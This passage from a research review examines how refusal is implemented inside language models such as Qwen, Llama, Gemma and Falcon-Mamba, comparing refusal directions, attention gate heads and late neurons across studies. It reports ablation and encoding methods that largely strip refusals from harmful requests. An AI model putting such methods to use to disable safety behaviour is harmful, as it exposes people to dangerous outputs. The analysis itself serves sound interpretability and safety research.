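Other edits do change refusal in Gemma-2-9B, so the 0% result doesn't mean that the mechanism can't be edited. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, removing features linked to harmful content at layers 20 and 31 changed how far the model complied, but removing them at layer 9 had almost no effect. As described earlier, removing a single direction based on a broad mixture of prompts also turned most of this model's refusals into answers.

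The extra normalisation complicates measurement, but there is little evidence that it changes how the model refuses. Training two networks that differ only in this step would test this directly.

### Training method

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* provides the most controlled evidence on the effect of training. The researchers trained each of three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, preference training (with ORPO) and reasoning-augmented training. The last is supervised training on replies that also explain why the request is safe or harmful.

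They then used activation patching to test the feed-forward layers and leading attention heads within the five most influential layers, and scored each effect as a share of the difference between the harmful and harmless runs. A positive score means the component supports refusal, and a negative score means it opposes refusal.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
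| Supervised | A head in layer 30 has the largest effect (−0.33) | All tested components have similar effects (+0.24 to +0.47) | Feed-forward layers near the output support refusal |
| Reasoning-augmented | The layer 31 feed-forward layer dominates (+0.90) | Feed-forward layers have the largest effects (−0.44 in layer 39, +0.25 in layer 37) | The layer 31 feed-forward layer opposes refusal (−0.36) |
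| Preference | Effects are spread over feed-forward layers | As for supervised training | The layer 32 feed-forward layer (+0.48) outweighs the strongest head (+0.19) |

Within each model, the training method affected how refusal worked. In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised and preference training were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-augmented training. The starting model also mattered. In Qwen3-8B, feed-forward layers had the largest effect whichever method the researchers used, while in Llama-3.1-8B, changing the method moved the largest effect from an attention head to feed-forward layers.

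The head in Llama-3.1-8B works against refusal (its effect is negative), so it isn't a gate head of the kind Frank describes. The effect was weaker after reasoning-augmented training (−0.20) and preference training (−0.15).

In Gemma-2-9B after supervised and preference training, swapping any one component had a large effect. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* describes this pattern as redundant, but it seems to be the opposite, because changing one component should have little effect if others can stand in for it. Five effects of +0.24 would add up to more than the whole difference between the two runs. Perhaps refusal needs all these components at once, or perhaps almost any swap in this model shifts the measure. Swapping randomly chosen components would help tell these explanations apart.

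The results for reasoning-augmented training have a similar problem. After this training, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B write out their reasoning before they answer. Late layers in a reasoning model can suppress words like "Sorry" at the first token because the reasoning has to start there. If the scores come from that token, the negative effects in these two models may have little to do with refusal.

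Other differences between the training runs make it harder to attribute the results to the method alone. Supervised and reasoning-augmented training used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Preference training needed pairs of replies, so it used a different dataset of 11,179 prompts. The trained models also differed in how well they refused. On one set of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies 34% of the time after supervised training and 1% after preference training. Some of the internal differences may therefore reflect stronger refusal rather than a different way of producing it.

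The researchers used the same random seed throughout, so we don't know how much two training runs of the same method would differ. Repeating such a comparison with several seeds would be the most useful next step. Their measurements varied somewhat even without retraining. When they ran one trained version of Gemma-2-9B twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from a refusal to an answer.

The amount of training may matter as much as the method. *Objective Matters* (2026) finds that models fine-tuned with different objectives were about equally vulnerable to adversarial prompts after 25,000–50,000 tokens of training, but differed sharply after 200,000–400,000. The study measured behaviour rather than mechanisms, but it suggests that comparing models after brief training could miss differences that appear later.

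Some of what looks like an effect of the starting model may come from its pretraining data. According to *Base LLMs refuse too*, some base models already refuse harmful requests, though less often than chat models. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat training strengthened an existing refusal direction. In LLaMA 1 7B, chat training seems to have added different representations and mechanisms. LLaMA 1's training data predates the release of ChatGPT, so it couldn't have contained ChatGPT's refusals.

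The base models in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* also behaved differently before any safety training. Qwen3-8B gave harmful replies to 33% of one set of requests, compared with 66% for Llama-3.1-8B and 72% for Gemma-2-9B. It also refused 17% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 6% for Llama and 0.4% for Gemma. Qwen3-8B may therefore have already had more of a refusal mechanism for post-training to build on. The study's "architecture" effect combines the effects of the network's design and everything the model learned in pretraining.

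Frank's study includes a pair of models that better separates the effects of design and training. Zhipu developed both GLM-4-9B and GLM-Z1-9B with the same design, but trained GLM-Z1-9B for reasoning with reinforcement learning. Of 16 political questions in Chinese, GLM-4-9B refused three and GLM-Z1-9B refused four. But on a scale from 1 for neutral to 5 for pure propaganda, an AI judge rated GLM-4-9B's answers 1.08 and GLM-Z1-9B's 3.75. So models with the same design can treat the same topic very differently, though Frank didn't compare how the two produce their replies.

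### Model generation

In his later work on routing, Frank looked for the heads that contribute most to the refusal signal in three generations of Qwen. Any two generations shared at most 2 of their top 20 heads, and he concludes that the circuit had moved to different heads.

About half of the heads ranked 7th to 20th in Qwen3-8B change when Frank uses different prompts. Two lists for the same model might therefore share around 13 heads, so an overlap of 0–2 is very low.

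However, we would expect a low overlap even if the mechanism hadn't changed. A head's label only gives its position in the network. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36, so head 17 of layer 17 in one has no special relationship to head 17 of layer 17 in the other. If the labels were arbitrary, two lists of 20 heads from a network with 1,152 heads would share 0.35 heads on average. To show that the mechanism had changed, Frank would need to compare what the heads do, for example whether a gate still triggers later heads.

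He does find a weaker refusal signal in the Qwen3.5 models, where the largest direct contribution from any head was 0.05–0.15, down from 0.38 in Qwen3-8B. But these models also refuse political questions less often, so the weaker signal could mean that the developer changed the policy but not the mechanism.

| Model | Refusals of 16 political questions in Chinese | Slant of the answers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
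| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose before they fell, and the numbers are very small. Two of the answers from Qwen3.5-9B were short scripted statements that the AI judge also labelled as similar to refusals. In his later paper, Frank describes the same generations differently, with refusals falling from 33% to zero and slant rising from 3.25 to 5.0. In both accounts, the newest models answer more often and with more slant.

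The neuron ablations provide better evidence that the mechanism depends on model generation. Removing 50 neurons had no effect in the Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 models that Liu and colleagues tested, but lowered the gap by 39% in Gemma-3-4B. This difference between Gemma generations is as large as the difference between Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, which belong to different families.

Liu and colleagues also compared two models of about the same size, and report FFN/Skip ratios of 0.57 for Qwen3-4B and 0.32 for Qwen3.5-4B. They attribute such differences to changes in the post-training recipe. But a new generation can also have a new design and new pretraining data, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these changed the ratio.

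### What size explains

To isolate the effect of size, we need to compare models of different sizes from the same generation. As shown earlier, removing 50 neurons had almost the same effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, despite their very different FFN/Skip ratios.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* covers a wider range of model sizes. The researchers removed the 0.1% of feed-forward activations they had linked to refusal and measured how often each model still refused 100 harmful requests.

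| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 18% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% | 12% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 8% | 90% |

The effect does not rise or fall steadily with model size in either family. It was smallest at 3 billion parameters in both, and the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 72 billion parameters gave almost the same result.

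Removing a single refusal direction also gives mixed results. In Winninger's tests of Qwen3 models, it worked much less well in the larger ones, but *Refusal Structure Across Models* found that it worked far better in Llama-3.1-8B than in the two smaller Llama models. Size may matter within Qwen3, but it doesn't explain the differences between families.

### How much depends on the test

Three studies of Qwen3 reach different conclusions about whether attention or feed-forward layers matter more.

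| Study | Model | Prompts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Harmful requests | 50 late feed-forward neurons control the opening of a refusal |
| Frank | Qwen3-8B | Political questions | Attention heads carry about 77% of the signal |
| *Beyond Shallow Alignment* | Qwen3-8B, trained from the base model | Harmful requests | Feed-forward layers dominate |

The studies differ in model size, topic or training, and any of these could explain the disagreement. They also looked for different components. Liu and colleagues ranked only feed-forward neurons, so they couldn't have found a gate head. Frank searched for individual heads and measured the feed-forward contribution only as a total.

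*Beyond Shallow Alignment* compared whole feed-forward layers with single attention heads, which favours the feed-forward layers. Swapping all the heads in a layer together would be fairer.

The topic can change whether attention or feed-forward layers contribute more of the signal. Frank found that feed-forward layers in Qwen3-8B contributed about 23% of the signal on questions about many political topics but about 61%, by the same measure, on questions about a single topic. The 23% figure needs confirming, because Frank gives the same split of 77% and 23% for a different way of dividing up the signal.

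How neurons are selected can reverse a comparison between families. Liu and colleagues also selected neurons with three gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients. These methods measure how sensitive the refusal logit gap is to each neuron. The table shows how far the gap fell when they removed each ranking's top 50 neurons.

| Model | Their own method | Integrated gradients | Best of all four methods |
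|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 29% | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 38% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 63% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 64% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 43% | 43% |

The paper's own method makes refusal look much more concentrated in Qwen3-4B than in Llama-3.2-3B, but integrated gradients makes it look more concentrated in Llama-3.2-3B. The best result for each model is the fairest measure of concentration, because a method that picks the wrong neurons makes refusal look more spread out than it is. By that measure, refusal is more concentrated in three of the Qwen models than in both Llama models, but less concentrated in Qwen3.5-2B.

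The refusal direction researchers find also depends on the method they use to find it. Kazei's six candidate refusal directions in Qwen3-1.7B formed two groups, one from comparing activations and the other from measuring effects on output words. Cosine similarities were 0.33–0.64 within each group and 0.09–0.27 between the groups. If one study uses one kind of direction in Llama and another study uses the other kind in Qwen, a difference between their results could therefore come from the methods rather than the model families.

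Small samples can also make a model look misleadingly different from others. When Frank estimated the safety direction in Yi-1.5-9B from 8 pairs of prompts, its cosine with the political direction was 0.83, unlike in the other models. With 120 pairs, it was 0.06. He recommends using at least 60–90 pairs for such comparisons.

To find out whether the disagreement about Qwen3 is real, someone would need to run both the neuron test and the head test on one model with the same prompts. Until then, the disagreement isn't evidence that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have different refusal mechanisms.

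### Is the family the right unit?

In the comparison of eight Llama and Qwen models, ablation had a larger average effect on the Qwen models. The average relative fall in refusals was 78% for Qwen and 62% for Llama. Scores on a scale from refusal to full compliance rose by an average of 31% in the Qwen models but only 6% in the Llama models, so many of the Llama replies that no longer counted as refusals probably still gave little help.

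But the differences within a family are larger. The family averages are 16 percentage points apart, while in the four Qwen2.5 models alone, the ablation removed between 36% and 98% of refusals. Knowing only that a model belonged to Qwen2.5 was therefore not enough to predict how well the ablation would work.

A model can also resemble one from another family more closely than one from its own. After reasoning-augmented training, Gemma-2-9B's pattern of effects was closer to that of Llama-3.1-8B with the same training than to that of Gemma-2-9B with supervised or preference training. The developer's name does not always show which family a model belongs to, either. DeepSeek made the 7B model in Frank's study by training a Qwen2.5 network on the outputs of DeepSeek's own larger model, so it could reasonably be counted in either family.

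The right unit of study is therefore the individual released model, with its particular size, generation and post-training. The family is still useful for deciding what to test first. For example, it makes sense to start with late feed-forward neurons in a new Qwen model, and to check the effect of the extra normalisation before ablating neurons in a Gemma model. But a result from one member of a family doesn't establish the mechanism in another, and further training could change the mechanism even in the model where researchers found it.

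## Whether the accounts describe rival mechanisms or stages of one process

Every model could contain a refusal direction, an attention gate and late neurons, although the comparisons so far treat them as alternatives. A study that reports a gate and one that reports late neurons may have found different parts of the same process. If so, grouping models by mechanism would only show which test researchers ran on each model.

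### The objection, premise by premise

1. Any model that refuses harmful requests has to recognise harm, turn that into a decision and write a refusal.
2. The three accounts describe different parts of this sequence. The gate helps to produce a decision signal, the refusal direction carries it, and the late neurons turn it into words.
3. Each study used a method that could find only one part.
4. So a model in which researchers found a gate may have late neurons too, and the other way round.
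5. Therefore the three labels don't divide models into kinds.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, except for its claim that a decision comes between detecting harm and producing a refusal. A network could instead connect many signs of harm directly to refusing words. But the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, which is some evidence for a separate decision step, at least in the models where researchers have compared them.

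Premise 3 has good support. Frank searched for individual heads and writes that his work shows where the direction described by Arditi and colleagues originates. Liu and colleagues ranked only feed-forward neurons and write that they locate the same direction's feed-forward sources. Both can be right only if each found one contributor among several.

Both claims are uncertain because neither is based on the original direction itself. Frank's evidence for the gate in Qwen3-8B comes from political questions, and Liu and colleagues used a direction computed from the output matrix, which they call an analogue of the original. A direct test would remove the gate or the neurons and measure how much activation remains along the original direction.

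Frank's steering experiment also suggests that the gate is not the origin of refusal. At the detection layer, which comes before the gate, he took the difference between the average activations for sensitive and control questions and subtracted increasing multiples of it. Refusals of questions about Tiananmen fell from 100% to zero, so a direction that controls refusal already exists before the gate acts. That direction may represent only the sensitive topic, with a separate refusal direction appearing later, but a difference of means isn't enough to determine which is the case.

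### The stages within one model

The best case for a sequence of stages comes from putting Frank's measurements of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, in order.

| Layers | What Frank found there |
|---|---|
| 15–16 | Activations distinguish sensitive from ordinary uses of the same word |
| 17 | The gate head attends to the sensitive word |
| 22–23 | Amplifier heads attend to formatting and position, not content |
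| 24 | Refusing words first appear among the predictions, for 7% of prompts |
| 30–35 | Many heads write the refusal score; refusing words appear for 17% of prompts by the end |

The gate ranks second among all heads by contribution just after it acts, but is no longer in the top 20 at the output. Frank interprets this as later heads taking over its signal. However, he measures the first rank along the political direction and the second by contribution to refusal words, so some of the drop may come from the change of measure.

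The late neurons in Qwen3-4B, which also has 36 layers, are at about the same depth as the last row. The amplifier heads could plausibly drive such neurons, but showing this would require both measurements on one model.

Frank's rescue experiment on Phi-4-mini is better evidence that each stage drives the next than the order of the layers, which doesn't prove it. He encoded 120 harmful requests so that the model treated them as puzzles and refused none of them. When he copied in the gate head's activation from the plain version of each request, the model refused 58, so the later stages could still produce a refusal once they received the missing signal.

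Earlier, editing the same gate on plain requests left 32 of 33 refusals in place. The gate can therefore start a refusal about half the time, but refusals rarely depend on it. In Qwen3-8B, the rescue restored no refusals, although Frank tried it on only eight prompts. Both models may have the same stages, but one head has far more influence in Phi-4-mini.

### Where training changes the weights

Liu and colleagues compared weights in Qwen2.5-7B and found changes above their threshold only in the attention weights and in none of the 50 late neurons. If the accounts describe stages of one process, that would also explain this result.

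If training rerouted signals through existing neurons, as they suggest, then it acted on attention, and its effect reaches the output through the late neurons. The attention and late-neuron accounts could then both be right about this model.

The zero overlap adds nothing to this argument because it follows from the first finding. If no feed-forward weight changed by more than the threshold, no feed-forward neuron could be on the list.

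A threshold for single weights can also miss small changes that add up. Suppose a neuron has 4,000 input weights, training raises each by 0.001, and every input is 1. No weight has changed much, but the neuron's total input has risen by 4. The comparison therefore locates the largest individual changes, but the changes with the largest effect may be elsewhere.

To test the causal claim, researchers could put the chat model's attention weights into the base model and see whether the refusal logit gap rises from the base model's 4 towards the chat model's 16. But in the similar swaps described earlier, Llama-2-7B's chat model stayed almost as safe with its base model's attention weights, and transplants in two other model families transferred refusal mainly through feed-forward weights. Training may therefore act on different stages in different models.

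### Refusal without attention

If refusal is the same process everywhere, it should survive a change of network design. State-space models allow a demanding test because they have no attention. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, whereas a state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size, its state, and updates it at each token. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* mainly studies Falcon-Mamba-7B, in which each layer computes

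$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $h_t$ is the state, and $y_t$ is the output that the layer adds to the residual stream. $A$ and $D$ are fixed after training, while $B_t$, $C_t$ and the step size $\Delta_t$ depend on the token. If $A$ is −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and takes in little of the new token, while a step size of 2 keeps 14% of the old state and takes in much more of the new token.

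Falcon-Mamba has no attention heads or feed-forward layers, so it can't have a gate head or late feed-forward neurons. Its step size controls how much each token changes the state, as a gate might, and a probe can detect harm from it, but refusal evidently didn't depend on the step size varying from token to token. With the step size replaced by a constant, the model refused 23 of 24 prompts, compared with 22 before.

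The researchers then tested whether a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B also controls refusal in models with other designs. They ran both models on the same harmful and harmless prompts and looked for the rotation $R$ that brings the source activations $X_s$ closest to the target activations $X_t$:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert R X_s - X_t\rVert$$

They rotated Llama's refusal direction in this way and removed the rotated direction from the target model. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that received an unsafe reply. RWKV-6 is another design without attention, and Zamba2 combines state-space layers with attention.

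| Target | Unmodified | Rotated direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space outputs | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention outputs | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The direction clearly affects refusal in Falcon-Mamba. The evidence for RWKV-6 is weaker, because removing a random direction also had a large effect. In Zamba2, refusal depended much more on the state-space outputs than on the attention outputs.

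The experiment shows that a single direction can control refusal without attention, but it doesn't show that the two models compute refusal in the same way. The paper argues that the result shows a shared representation of refusal, because a rotation can't reshape a space. But a rotation can turn any single direction into any other, and the researchers fitted this one on harmful and harmless prompts, so a good fit has to line up the difference between the two groups. The rotated direction had a cosine of 0.998 to Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction, and removing the model's own direction gave almost the same result, 41.5%. The experiment was therefore close to a repeat of the ordinary ablation.

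A test on new kinds of harm gives better evidence that the models share something. The researchers fitted the rotation and a harm probe on seven categories of prompts and tested them on an eighth. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one. Falcon-Mamba's own probe and the one carried over from Llama both averaged 0.95. On discrimination, the hardest category, both fell, to 0.78 and 0.75. So the same kinds of harm seem to be easy or difficult for both models to recognise. This supports a shared first stage but gives little evidence about the later ones.

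### Learned maps between transformers

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, carried refusal directions between 11 chat models from five families. For each pair, they used ridge regression to learn a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's. They then carried the source model's refusal direction through the map, added it to the target's activations on harmless prompts and measured how often the target refused. They report the effect as a share of what the target's own direction achieves:

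$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0}$$

$E_0$ is the refusal rate without steering. If a model refuses 0% of harmless prompts without steering, 80% when steered with its own direction, and 43% when steered with the carried one, recovery is 54%.

That was the average for maps fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions, and adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised it to 102%. A map fitted only on school mathematics reached 2%, and random directions reached at most 1%. With the extra prompts, directions carried over as well between model families as within them.

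Armstrong and colleagues explain the difference by coverage. A map can't learn what to do with a direction along which its training prompts never vary. They measure this with a score $c$ from 0 to 1 and prove that, if the two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

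where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. The average score was 0.88 for the general map and 0.995 with harmful and harmless prompts added. In the best case, with $\kappa = 1$, the angle is then at most about 28 degrees for the first and 6 degrees for the second.

The 102% figure may be weaker evidence than it looks that refusal works alike in all these models. Armstrong and colleagues conclude from it that the mechanism corresponds, but they also recovered 97% with the target's own direction, which they computed from the same 32 prompts without any other model. The extra prompts may therefore let the map rebuild a direction that was already easy to find in the target.

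The lower figure is more informative because the map was fitted on ordinary questions, without the harmful and harmless requests needed to rebuild the direction. It still carried about half the effect, which suggests that the models organise their activations in similar ways beyond the contrast used to define refusal. The similarity is uneven, with average recovery ranging from 12% when Qwen2.5-7B was the target to 81% for Gemma-2-2B.

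### Does the map explain Frank's failed transfer?

Frank's political direction from Qwen3-8B failed in GLM-4-9B, which he attributes to differences in how developers' models arrange their routing. But separately trained models can represent the same thing along different directions, and a learned map could correct for that. Suppose two models have activations with two numbers, and one represents refusal as (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1). Copying the direction from one model to the other does nothing because the cosine between the two directions is 0, but it works perfectly if the direction is first rotated by a quarter turn.

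The refusal directions of Llama and Falcon-Mamba, for example, had a cosine of 0.01 before rotation, about as low as the cosine between Frank's two directions, but the rotated direction controlled refusal.

We can still only infer that a map would have made Frank's transfer work. Armstrong and colleagues tested neither of his models and studied harmful requests, not political ones. GLM-4-9B also refused few political questions before any edit, so an edit could change little. Someone could fit a map between the two models on some political topics and test it on others. They would also need to compare the transferred direction with one computed directly in GLM-4-9B, because otherwise success might again mean only that the map had rebuilt GLM-4-9B's own direction.

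### Why shared stages can still need different interventions

Even if every model has the same stages, premise 5 matters less than it seems to. Suppose two invented models, P and Q, both use gates to trigger groups of writing neurons. P has one gate and two groups, either of which can write a refusal, while Q has two gates, either of which can trigger its one group.

| Edit | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
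| None | Refuses | Refuses |
| Remove one gate | Answers | Refuses |
| Remove one group of writing neurons | Refuses | Answers |

Refusal has the same detecting, routing and writing stages in both models, but to make it more robust, a developer would need to add a second gate in P and a second group of writing neurons in Q. The developer couldn't tell which change a model needs from the shared stages alone.

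Real models also differ in where an intervention works. Armstrong and colleagues had decided in advance to steer halfway through each network. To check whether this disadvantaged some models, they added each model's own refusal direction at three depths and recorded the highest refusal rate on harmless prompts.

| Model | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
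| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Steering worked early but not late in Llama-3.1-8B, and only late in Qwen2.5-72B. The labels "Late Decision" for Llama-3.1 and "Early Divergence" for Qwen-2.5 would suggest the reverse. The results fit the idea that the models share a process that determines refusal at a different depth in each.

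However, Armstrong and colleagues added each direction at the same depth where they estimated it, so a failure could mean that the direction was poor or that the layer was wrong. The Falcon-Mamba study separated these possibilities at a finer scale, using refusal directions to defend the model against adversarial prompts. A direction estimated from the layers' fresh outputs reduced unsafe replies to 6%, whether the researchers added it to those outputs or to the residual stream. A direction estimated from the residual stream left the rate at 100% and broke down the output. The result therefore depended on where they estimated the direction rather than where they added it. Making the same comparison across depths would show whether refusal is really determined at different points in Llama and Qwen.

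The stages account is also less useful when an edit targets a particular component. Falcon-Mamba may perform the same steps as Llama, but it has no attention heads to edit. The two models could share a mechanism if "mechanism" means the function, but not if it means the parts that carry out the function.

### Different mechanisms or a different balance

To tell these apart in two transformers, researchers would need to measure how much of the signal passes through each stage. For the gate stage, they could switch the recognition signal from its harmless to its harmful value and record the rise $T$ in the refusal logit gap. They would then repeat this while holding the gate heads at their harmless values, which gives a smaller rise $T_g$. The share that passes through the gate is

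$$1 - \frac{T_g}{T}$$

If the gap rises by 8 normally and by 6 with the gate held fixed, the gate accounts for 25% of the rise. If it accounted for 75% in another model, that would show that the two models rely on the same stages in different proportions.

A share near zero would suggest a different mechanism, but only if it stayed near zero when the researchers also held fixed any heads that could act as backups. They would have to hold these heads fixed after the recognition signal has reached the final token, because information about the request can reach that token only through attention.

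| Result in two models | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Later parts follow earlier ones in both, but by different amounts | A different balance |
| One stage has backups in only one of the models | A different balance |
| Blocking a whole stage, backups included, ends refusal in one model and has no effect in the other | Different mechanisms |
| Late neurons follow the decision signal in one model and respond directly to signs of harm in the other | Different mechanisms |
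| A direction copied without a map has no effect | Neither |

Learned maps could also provide a stricter test than transferring a single direction. Researchers could take prompts that one model refuses and the other answers, and map the refusing model's full activations into the other model partway through its computation. If the second model then refused those prompts, but didn't refuse when given mapped activations from prompts that both models answer, this would suggest that its later stages can use the first model's decision. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the map itself might be at fault.

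## Whether one model uses one mechanism for every refusal

The balance between the stages of refusal could also differ between kinds of request to the same model, so a diagnosis made with one kind may be wrong for another. Researchers usually test a model on plainly harmful requests, but an engineer may want to change its behaviour elsewhere, such as in conversations about mental health or when the model operates software. The mechanism might vary with the reason for refusing, the subject, how the request reaches the model, or whether the rule comes from training or from the prompt.

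### Missing knowledge and safety

A model should decline a question about a nonexistent person because it has no answer, and it should decline a request for a stranger's phone number because answering could cause harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares these two kinds of refusal using sets of four matched questions. In one set, every question asks how to find a phone number, and only the person or organisation changes.

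| | Calls for a refusal | Calls for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A fictional character | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named resident of the user's apartment building | The building's management office |

The researchers used 213 such sets and six models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, and a version of each that they had fine-tuned to make both kinds of refusal. They kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended.

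They computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind of refusal. The cosine between the knowledge and safety directions peaked at 0.70–0.79, between a quarter and halfway through the network. They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92–0.95 onto a shared direction midway between the two, with a remainder of 0.32–0.39. These figures aren't further evidence of overlap, because both follow from the cosine $c$:

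$$\text{projection} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{remainder} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

A cosine of 0.75, for example, always gives a projection of 0.94 and a remainder of 0.35.

Probes transferred much better from safety questions to knowledge questions than the reverse. A probe trained to tell unsafe questions from their controls correctly classified 80–86% of the knowledge questions and their controls. A probe trained on the knowledge questions correctly classified only 58–63% of the safety questions, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared part of the mechanism, while knowledge refusals rely more on a separate assessment of whether the question is answerable.

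Another explanation is that the knowledge probe learned to recognise invented names, and that doesn't help with the safety questions. The gap between the probes was present from the early layers, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a difference in how the model decides to refuse.

The matching may also exaggerate the overlap. The knowledge questions use the same templates as the unsafe ones to keep the wording similar, in categories such as malware, surveillance and forged documents. A request to track a fictional person may look harmful as well as unanswerable. If so, the "knowledge" direction would partly represent harm, and a safety probe would do well on these questions for that reason.

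The researchers propose that a model first commits to refusing, then specifies the reason in its last layers. In the fine-tuned Llama model's final layer, the shared direction raises the scores of words like "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separates words like "presently" from words like "illegal".

The positions of the attention heads fit this order less well. In the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, the five heads that contribute most to the shared direction are in the last fifth of the network, well after the point where the knowledge and safety directions are most similar. If the decision whether to refuse is already fixed at that point, these heads can only strengthen it or write it to the output. In the fine-tuned Gemma model, the top heads are between 12% and 60% of the way through the network. A search for the shared part of refusal would therefore have to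 cover different depths in these models.

Adding either direction made the models refuse more of the control questions, strongly in Llama and only slightly in Gemma. The study didn't test subtracting them, so it doesn't show whether either kind of refusal depends on the shared direction.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) tested both addition and subtraction, mainly in Qwen3-4B. They use "abstention" for any withheld answer and distinguish three causes: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge, and conflict with human values. For each cause, they computed a direction from 64 pairs of prompts that share a template and differ only in the part that calls for abstention. For example, they paired a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with the same question about an invented novel.

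Subtracting each direction in the middle layers reduced its own kind of abstention. Subtracting the ambiguity direction also affected abstention on questions about missing knowledge, but not refusals of harmful requests. Subtracting either the missing-knowledge direction or the harm direction affected both other kinds. In one example, the model didn't recall a film character who doesn't exist, but after the harm direction was subtracted, it named an invented actress who had supposedly played her. So an edit meant to reduce safety refusals can also make a model invent facts.

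The three directions were nevertheless close to perpendicular. Where each worked best, the cosine was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Random directions typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero.

Even a small overlap between two directions may matter if the push is strong. Itai and colleagues moved activations by 16 units. Because the harm and missing-knowledge directions have a cosine of 0.19, a push of that size along the harm direction also moves activations about 3 units along the missing-knowledge direction. They report noticeable effects even from small pushes. Alternatively, later layers may turn separate signals into the same refusal, which could also explain why the 11 directions that Joad and colleagues compared had such similar effects.

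The cosine of 0.19 is far below the 0.70–0.79 from the matched sets. Itai and colleagues studied a different model, which was writing out its reasoning, and compared directions from slightly different layers. The prompts may matter more, because their missing-knowledge questions are ordinary trivia with an invented name, and nothing about them suggests harm.

They also found that directions from template pairs had larger effects than directions from unrelated collections of prompts, but they tested both on template pairs, which favours the first kind. The overlap a study finds between knowledge and safety refusals therefore depends on its prompts as well as on the model.

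### Suicide and self-harm

Even among safety refusals, the components a model uses might depend on the subject of the prompt. Liu and colleagues report that in Qwen3-4B, the neurons for suicide-related prompts overlap by 66% with their general set of refusal neurons, so two sets of 50 neurons would share 33.

This is weak evidence for neurons specific to suicide, because the method produces similar differences even when the behaviour is the same. When Liu and colleagues selected neurons for sycophancy using three ways of changing the prompt, the sets shared 30–35 of their 50 neurons. To show that some neurons are specific to suicide, they would need to remove only the neurons outside the general set and find that refusals about suicide weaken more than other refusals.

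*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar et al., 2026) tested whether a general refusal direction also controls how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The disclosures, which came from social media posts, express distress and don't ask for dangerous information, so a refusal can leave someone without support.

The researchers computed the direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out everything about suicide and self-harm. They removed it in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that refused such posts most often. Each model's test sets contained every post it had originally refused and, where possible, an equal number it had engaged with. The table gives the range over three collections of posts.

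| Model | Explicit refusals | After removal | All refusals | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 20–31% | Under 1% | 35–40% | 10–19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19–27% | 0% | 30–39% | Under 1% |

"All refusals" includes replies that only refer the person elsewhere and generic replies that don't engage with the post. Removing a random direction had a much smaller effect. A direction found without any data about suicide therefore controls explicit refusals on this subject in both models, which is good evidence of a shared mechanism. But in Phi-4-mini, between a quarter and about half of the refusals remained in a softer form, so the direction doesn't account for all of this model's failures to engage.

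This result is compatible with the partial overlap in Qwen3-4B, since different neurons can write along the same direction.

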